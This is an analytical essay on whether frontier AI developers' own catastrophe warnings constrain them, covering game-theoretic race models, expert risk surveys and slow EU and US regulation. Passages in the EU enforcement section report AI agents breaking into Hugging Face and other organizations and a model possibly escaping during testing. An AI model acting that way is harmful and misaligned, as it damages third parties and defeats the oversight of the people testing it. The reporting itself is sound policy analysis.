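# Competition, slow regulation and whether AI developers' own risk warnings bind them

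## What developers have warned of, and how a warning can bind

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind, Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes Grok. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are some months behind. The heads of several frontier developers have said publicly that the technology they sell could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, but they have continued to build it.

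A risk warning is a recorded statement by a developer, its leaders or its staff that its technology could cause serious harm. A safety policy is a developer's document on how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, named two routes to large-scale devastation. People might deliberately misuse a model, for instance to make a biological weapon, or a model might act on its own against its designers' intentions. Since then, fear has also grown that AI systems will take over the design of their successors and that the process will move too fast for anyone to understand or stop. Some warnings now give short timescales. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks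 spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

### Early warnings and the odds of disaster

In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. That June, Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, reported a conference interview in which Altman said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, took the remark as at least partly a joke. Altman said more seriously in the same interview that, in Barack Obama's place, he would commit maybe $100 billion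 to AI safety. By the time Musk became OpenAI's co-chair alongside Altman that December, he had given $10 million for research on AI risk, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

Later warnings included personal estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, known in the field as "p(doom)". In July 2023 Amodei told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. By September 2025, in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he put the chance that they would go "really, really badly" at 25%. Musk has put his figure as high as 20%. After releasing a new Grok model in July 2025, he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to a bad outcome, since he would at least like to be alive to see it.

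Amodei's answers don't establish a rising trend, because the wording changed between them and he never said exactly what would count as "wrong" or "badly". Other people's figures are also poorly defined. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some speakers mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The same article reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, puts the risk at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls any figure a wild guess and considers the danger much smaller than that of nuclear war. These figures are poor forecasts, but they are still admissions of risk, and an aircraft maker would not be selling its next model if its chief executive had given it a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

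### Five kinds of warning

The best-known warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. Time pointed out that Musk had signed a letter two months earlier asking for a six-month pause in AI development, but the people running the leading developers had not. No Meta employee signed the May statement. Its organizers wanted to make it easier to talk about severe risks and to show experts how many of their peers took them seriously, and they probably succeeded. But the statement only warns of a danger and doesn't commit its signatories to doing anything new.

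A conditional pledge is a promise to take a stated step if a stated condition is met. In its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter gives as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models has the same form.

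The other three kinds differ mainly in who is speaking and to whom. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must tell investors about the risks to its business. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's list in October 2026 included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Developers also ask governments to act. By May 2023 Altman had publicly called for global AI regulation, though Time noted that he was also pushing back against the European Union's draft rules. Employees also speak for themselves, as 1,171 of them did in July 2026 in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). These kinds can overlap, since the staff who signed that statement, Amodei among them, were also making a request of the US government.

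Whether a warning constrains anyone depends mostly on whether it promises action or only describes a danger. A description can be false, but only a promise can be broken, and outsiders can detect the breach if the promise is precise enough. OpenAI's pledge was only moderately precise. The company left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and named no one besides itself to decide whether a rival was value-aligned or how close that rival was to building AGI.

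### When talk is cheap

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for what Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Cheap talk can still carry information, and knowing when it does helps in judging developers.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. The employer has a demanding job that suits a person of high ability and an undemanding job that suits a person of low ability. Suppose Sally's payoffs are these:

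| Sally's true ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 2 | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 1 |

Sally has no reason to lie, since each type of Sally wants the job that fits her. The employer can ask and believe the answer. If the low-ability payoff in the demanding job rises from 0 to 2, perhaps because that job pays better and nobody checks performance closely, a Sally of low ability will claim high ability too, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. In a third version, Sally wants to exaggerate only a little. Precise claims then lose credibility, but vague ones can still inform the employer, because the next available exaggeration would put her in a job she cannot handle.

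To judge a developer's warning, one should ask whether the company would want people to believe it even if the company thought the danger small. If warnings frighten customers and invite regulators, a developer that privately felt safe would keep quiet, so a warning is good evidence of sincere worry. But a developer might issue warnings whether or not it was worried if they advertise how powerful its product is. People often see warnings as this kind of advertising. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, posted that the odds of extinction within a decade were above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took the post for either a blunder or fear marketing, as it came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

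The early record is evidence against the theory that the warnings are marketing. Altman had no AI company to promote when he wrote his 2015 post, and developers' leaders have said much the same things since, while their commercial interests changed completely. The general worry, at least, is therefore more likely than not sincere, though that is little indication of whether they will act on it.

For that one would want a costly signal. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down. It describes four mechanisms:

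- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that costs little to keep and something to break.
- Sunk costs are spent at the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities. Musk's $10 million was a signal of this sort.
- Installment costs fall due over time, for example through continuing checks on how a company uses its AI chips.
- Reducible costs are also paid up front, but the sender can recover them later, as with an investment in models whose workings people can inspect more easily.

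Developers' promises mostly work by tying hands, which means making the promise harmful to break, and this mechanism has a known weakness. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals will be reassured only if breaking the promise would hurt even an aggressive US government more than it would help. Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which the gain from breaking the promise may be small at first but enormous by the time the promise matters. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people in charge or their aims change.

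Patell and Guest write about states, but the same reasoning applies to companies. A self-interested company will keep a promise only if, when the promise comes due, it would lose more than it gains by breaking it. A pledge to stop short of a very capable model comes due when that model exists or nearly does, so the gain from breaking the pledge is then about as large as it will ever be. OpenAI made its Charter pledge before it had a commercial product.

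### Three ways a statement can constrain its author

The law is the most obvious way to hold a developer to its warnings. A statute can require a developer to publish a safety policy and follow it, and a court can hold a company to what it told investors or use its warnings as evidence of what it knew. Legal duties matter mainly because someone outside the company can enforce them. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety policies in 2025, and found that most risk management remained voluntary while a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements. Some existing duties are also very loose, leaving a board a great many ways to comply. For example, Delaware law obliges Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those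 of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains.

An internal rule is weaker, because the company enforces it on itself. Anthropic's 2023 policy could change only with the approval of its board, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Such a rule slows a change and makes clear who approved it, but does not prevent it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance arrangements, rates developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest in design of all those it compares, because developers write the commitments, choose the criteria for judging them and revise them unilaterally, and no forum exists where they must justify a safety decision. OpenAI has often revised even its mission statement. Gioino (2026),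 in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit business.

The remaining possibility is that a warning changes a company's incentives. Staff may leave if the company calls its product dangerous and then behaves as though it had not; Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least 10 people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns by June 2025. Customers may want guarantees, and journalists can quote the warning against the chief executive. These pressures are real, but they do not all favor caution. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it later told investors that the resulting dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, as Nolan recounts.

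Insurance is likely to put the most pressure on developers over ordinary accidents, and less as the harm approaches the scale that the warnings describe. A premium charges for danger every year, whether or not anyone believes the warnings, but an insurer that cannot pay for the worst case cannot price it either. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole industry.

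As used here, a statement is binding if ignoring or departing from it has a consequence that the developer cannot remove by rewriting the statement. Whether a warning is binding therefore depends on what consequence follows if the developer ignores it, who can impose that consequence, and whether the developer can rewrite the warning first.

OpenAI's Charter pledge does badly on all three. The company named no penalty and gave no outsider the power to enforce the promise. In April 2026, Altman (2026) set out new operating principles in *Our principles* that omit the promise to step aside, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer do so. Altman did write that OpenAI expects that it will sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but this is weaker than the pledge and specifies no trigger. He also promised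 openness about when and why the principles change. OpenAI still had the old Charter on its website in June 2026, so it had not needed to rewrite the pledge to publish principles without it.

That same month, on 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's new models, and a day later Anthropic suspended access for every user, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic could not edit that order, though it was the government's statement and not one of the company's own warnings.

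### Timeline

- 2015: Altman calls superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence; in December he and Musk announce OpenAI.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter, with the pledge to stop competing with a safer project.
- March 2023: An open letter with Musk's signature asks for a six-month pause.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign the statement on extinction risk.
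- July 2023: Leading developers make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first safety policy.
- May 2024: Developers make further voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- September 2025: Amodei gives a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly".
- January 2026: Amodei warns of civilization-level damage in a 38-page essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed.
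- 7 April 2026: Anthropic withholds its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release over its hacking ability, as *The Deferral Trap* describes.
- 26 April 2026: OpenAI publishes new principles without the 2018 pledge.
- June 2026: The US government restricts two Anthropic models on the 12th and lifts the restrictions less than three weeks later.
- July 2026: Employees of frontier developers ask the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.
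- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and accuses frontier developers of gambling with people's lives.
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic files to sell shares and lists existential risk among the dangers to investors.

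## How competition keeps developers going despite their warnings

Developers usually say they keep going because no company can slow down alone. The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement also blamed "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman, whose company helped shape the wording, told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest". A simple game shows how pacing can be in everyone's interest and still not happen, and how much difference a sincere warning makes.

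### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for A, and B's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | B slows | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 4 | 1 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) defines as a situation where each player does better by defecting, but everyone would get more if all cooperated than if all defected.

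These numbers don't include the risk of catastrophe. Suppose both developers believe that if either races, each faces an expected loss of 2, such as a 10% chance of losing 20 in a disaster. Each developer's payoff is then 2 lower in every outcome except the one in which both slow down.

| | B slows | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows | 3 | −2 |
| A races | 2 | −1 |

A now prefers to slow down if B does (3 rather than 2), but still prefers to race if B races (−1 rather than −2), so both slowing and both racing are stable outcomes. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that it describes a race between states to build superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. The assurance game also fits developers whose leaders believe their own warnings about extinction.

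If both companies believe a warning, it can remove the incentive to race while a rival slows. The expected loss only has to exceed 1, which is what a developer gains by racing in that case. But the warning doesn't give a company a reason to slow alone. If B is racing anyway, A faces the same expected loss whether it races or slows, so slowing still leaves A worse off by 1.

If A puts the probability that B will slow at p, slowing is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) to A and racing is worth 2p − (1 − p), so slowing is better for A when p is above one half. B also has to believe the warning. If B's leaders dismiss it, they are still playing the first game and will race whatever A does. A can work this out, so A races too, even if its own leaders are frightened.

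The second table assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, which is questionable. Suppose instead that the expected loss is 2 with one developer racing and 3.5 with two. Then A gets −2.5 if both race and −2 if it slows alone, so A should slow down whatever B does. A company does better by slowing alone whenever its own racing adds more to its expected loss than slowing would cost it commercially.

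### How teams trade safety for speed

In these tables a developer either races or does not. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how much safety to give up. Their model has n teams, all trying to build the first powerful AI, and these variables:

- Capability, c, is a team's skill, which falls at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill decides the race, and a low μ means that cutting corners does.
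- Safety, s, runs from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Each team picks its own level.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0.

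When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But each of the n teams already had a 1-in-n chance of winning, and a winner that reduced its safety runs an extra risk ε of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), which grows with the number of teams and their enmity.

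Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
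| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up, and a leader that can see a rival close behind will give up safety to stay ahead. In a model where every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety is proportional to its lead, so a slim lead means hardly any safety.

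More teams usually mean more danger. The one exception is that extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 4, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team will rarely beat four others.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a similar factor in its game between a leading and a trailing state. A state that loses the race safely gets a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A smaller W makes a moratorium easier to defend on purely selfish grounds.

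In the 2013 model, no developer can decline to race, and the race has a finish line. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, worry less about a finish line in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), since companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead. They argue that drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make established industries pay for more of the harm they do. They think these pressures are weaker in AI.

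They list five things that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to something in the second table above. More trust raises p. The other four are a better payoff when both slow (the 3), a smaller loss from slowing alone (the −2), a smaller gain from racing alone (the 2) and a worse result when both race (the −1). The loss from slowing alone looks like the best target. If customers or governments rewarded the careful company enough to raise its −2 to −1, A would slow down if there were any chance that B would too.

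They propose correcting false beliefs about how far companies' interests conflict, doing safety research jointly, opening development to oversight and rewarding companies that meet standards. They also point out that the first company to enter a market often does not win it, because later entrants can copy its research and learn from its mistakes.

### Newer models and an experiment

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint is not if the firms start even. When the danger is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria,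 and when it is high, only pacing is. These results match the three versions of the two-developer game, in which racing causes no loss, a shared loss of 2, or a loss that grows with each racer.

When pacing works in their model, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader advances a chosen distance past the safety threshold and then waits. Restraint therefore starts with the leader. It is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

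In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing about rivals makes the race more dangerous because teams choose once and can use that knowledge only to decide how much to cut corners on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to what they see, which makes it safer for a firm to slow down first. Real developers can react too, so this newer model is probably the better guide. At present, though, public test scores show developers how close their rivals are, while the strongest models stay hidden. Developers may therefore feel pressure to cut corners without seeing enough of their rivals' work to slow down safely.

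In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect. He models three developers going through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If they race, each spending half its computing power on research, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so his results illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of the real danger.

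Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole period. Under a common rule that binds all three developers, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to make up for a month's lost profit. A racing developer requires 0.083, 33 times as much. It counts only a third of the danger it adds, which triples the required reduction to 0.0075. The other 0.075 or so is needed because a month's delay also lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize. Under the common rule, the period would last 69 months, with a 6% probability of catastrophe.

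This gap depends heavily on the assumed danger. If the racing probability is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

Evidence on how people behave in such races is more limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

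The hypotheses registered in advance failed. People took the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people, the rival's last move was the most robust predictor. The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high when the rival had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

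The setback hit only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not test how people act when a catastrophe would be shared. It does suggest that a rival's behavior can influence a player's choices more than the danger itself. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models in the same race and found that they used more extreme policies than people had, but this is probably weak evidence about how companies behave.

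### How close the race is

The leading AI developers' best models are very close in capability. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data to May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. At that pace, its lead over Meta was about three months of progress.

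The same data show how quickly developers respond to each other's releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a leading model on 5 February 2026. OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 in four steps that averaged 40 days, and Anthropic's last two Opus upgrades took about ten weeks each. Some of these were small improvements, and better methods could partly explain the short intervals, but a company that skipped two rounds of releases would fall noticeably behind.

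Open-weight models add pressure from behind. Anyone can download and run them, and most of the best are Chinese. Estimates of their lag vary with the test:

| Source | What it compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | General capability, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
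| Epoch AI | Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private tests may mean that developers tune open models to questions they can see. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported that the best open models scored 54 on another index in April, compared with 57 to 60 for the leading closed models. Later in the year Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Interconnects described as the closest an open model had come to the frontier since DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third overall.

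Given a lag of four to ten months between closed and open models, the closed developers could all stop improving their models for roughly that long before anyone could download one as good as theirs. They might have longer if open developers partly train on the outputs of closed models, a technique known as distillation, because open developers would then slow down somewhat when the leaders stopped.

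### What 272 experts expected

None of these figures measures how much harm the competition might do. The main source on that is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds.

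The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each risk in their own field, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than extinction. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

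The experts estimated a 16.6% chance (confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as they were. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of any risk with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

When the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competition fell by more than half, to 7%. Their estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons fell by a little over two fifths, to 12% each. The experts apparently thought competition would be easier to fix than the technology. Saeri and colleagues warn that their study design can't show why some estimates fell further than others, and they didn't tell the experts which countermeasures to imagine.

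The absolute numbers deserve less weight than the ranking. As few as 34 experts rated some risks, many participants had put themselves forward, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than good generalist forecasters do. Competition was also not among the five risks the whole panel most often named as a top concern. But the panel agreed that developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, bear primary responsibility for most of the risks. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers will not be enough, because a company that slows down bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit.

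### Could one developer slow down alone?

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) sets out the usual argument that a company pausing while others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and that the world would be no safer. These are separate claims, and the evidence for each is weaker than developers suggest.

Whether slowing down would ruin a company depends on how much it slows and for how long. In Gan's model, a developer that halves its research computing finishes the takeoff period in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is this short partly because the developer's total computing power keeps doubling every six months. By his formula, its chance of winning the prize against two rivals at full speed falls from 33% to about 27%. That is a modest loss for a company that has warned of human extinction, and the company could offset some of it by selling the freed computing power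 to customers, which Gan leaves out.

A developer that stops completely loses more ground. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a leader could pause alone for about 12 months before a follower overtook it, but that figure mostly reflects the catch-up time used as an input. Four American developers are about three months apart, so the time any one of them could pause appears far shorter. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that a developer can make up some of the lost ground because its computing power keeps growing during the pause. But catching up very quickly might itself be dangerous.

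Financial commitments make stopping even harder. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic had entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. These agreements commit Anthropic to growth, although a company can also bind itself to restraint. They are one reason Anthropic would struggle to slow down, but its leaders signed them years after they had started warning about the technology.

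In Gan's model, restraint by one developer is not futile, because it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. Gan stresses that this is only 27% of what a common rule would achieve, but few safety measures could reduce the risk as much. About 14 of those 18 percentage points follow directly from his assumption that each of the three developers contributes a third of the danger. The rest arise because the other two respond by cutting research from 50% of their computing to 35%. If the commercial prize were smaller, they might respond to mild restraint by speeding up instead.

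Supporters of a unilateral pause also expect it to shock governments and embarrass rivals into following. Skeptics reply that a company could do this only once, and that the company would lose its influence if nobody followed. Both views are guesses, since no leading developer has tried a long pause alone. China is the harder case, and Amodei has said that a perceived need to stay ahead of it limits how far democracies can control the pace of AI development. He has also said that the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely.

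Amodei's older argument for staying in the race is that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which rivals have to match a leading developer's good safety practices to keep their staff, their customers and the goodwill of regulators. A dozen companies published or updated safety policies in 2025, two years after Anthropic's first, which is some evidence for this. Governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. Some of these policies contain competitor clauses, which tie a developer's safeguards to what its rivals do.

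The main objection is that joining a race speeds it up. In Gan's model, adding a third developer to two raises the share of computing each devotes to research from 11% to 50%, shortens the takeoff period from 28 months to 18 and raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. Gan holds the total danger at any given speed constant, so the whole increase comes from faster racing. Suppose the newcomer then starts an extraordinarily successful race to the top, persuading all three to raise the share of computing they devote to safety from 5% to 25%. They race harder still, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%, roughly what it was before the newcomer joined.

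A developer may still think it should win because its rivals are more reckless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a problem of this kind the Saviour's Trap and links it to differences in how much the racers invest in safety. Every developer can believe it is the careful one. Like enmity in the 2013 model, this belief makes second place look worse and cutting corners look more reasonable.

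The two defenses are also in tension, because the race to the top depends on one company's conduct changing what its rivals do, and the futility claim is that it doesn't. Both can be true if rivals copy precautions that barely hurt their competitive position, but not ones that hurt it a lot, such as going slower. That is quite plausible, but then Anthropic's example can't be expected to spread slower development, the precaution its own warnings most call for.

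## How governments respond to warnings, and which options close while they do

If no developer will slow down much alone, a government could require them all to, but governments are slow. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He worried that even their newest measures were at least a year behind the technology.

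Regulatory lag is the time between a risk becoming known and an enforceable rule on it taking effect. It has four stages. Officials must first recognize the risk and then decide on a rule. The rule must then enter into force, so that it legally binds companies. Finally, an authority needs the power and staff to enforce it.

The risk was public knowledge by May 2023 at the latest, when the statement on extinction appeared. Since then the European Union and the US government have got this far:

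| Stage | EU rules for the most advanced models | US federal rules for frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition | By May 2023 | By May 2023 |
| Decision | AI Act, June 2024 | Executive order, 30 October 2023 (rescinded 20 January 2025); second order, 2 June 2026 |
| Entry into force | Act in force 1 August 2024; duties from 2 August 2025 | Voluntary framework, early August 2026 |
| Enforcement | Powers from 2 August 2026; first formal requests 24 August 2026 | No general rule to enforce; export controls on one company in June 2026 |

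### Europe's deadlines

The EU took 38 months to get from the extinction statement to an enforceable rule, and about two thirds of that time passed after it had adopted the AI Act. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, but that draft had no rules for general-purpose models. The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*, but its duties start in stages. Developers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the Commission had no power to enforce these duties for the first year. It held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers instead, and it still prefers these to formal action.

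Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market. It already had an occasion to use these powers, because in July OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

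Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers began. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was asking the two companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response.

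Staffing is one reason for the slow start. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office has 34 people in its compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more, but hiring them depends on the 2027 budget. National authorities, which will enforce other parts of the Act, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

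Meanwhile the EU postponed another large part of the law. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The member states gave final approval on 29 June 2026. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* presents the change as a way to give companies legal certainty and make Europe more competitive. The delay took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

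This postponement didn't change the duties of frontier developers, so it doesn't mean that the EU ignored warnings of catastrophe. But the EU moved the date in about eight months, which is a reason to be careful about treating statutory dates as settled. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that the Greens and the Left in the European Parliament thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while several groups on the right and in the center wanted deeper cuts.

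The Trump administration has also been pressing the EU to go easier on American technology companies. When the European Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission will presumably take that threat into account when it considers fining OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Washington's reversals

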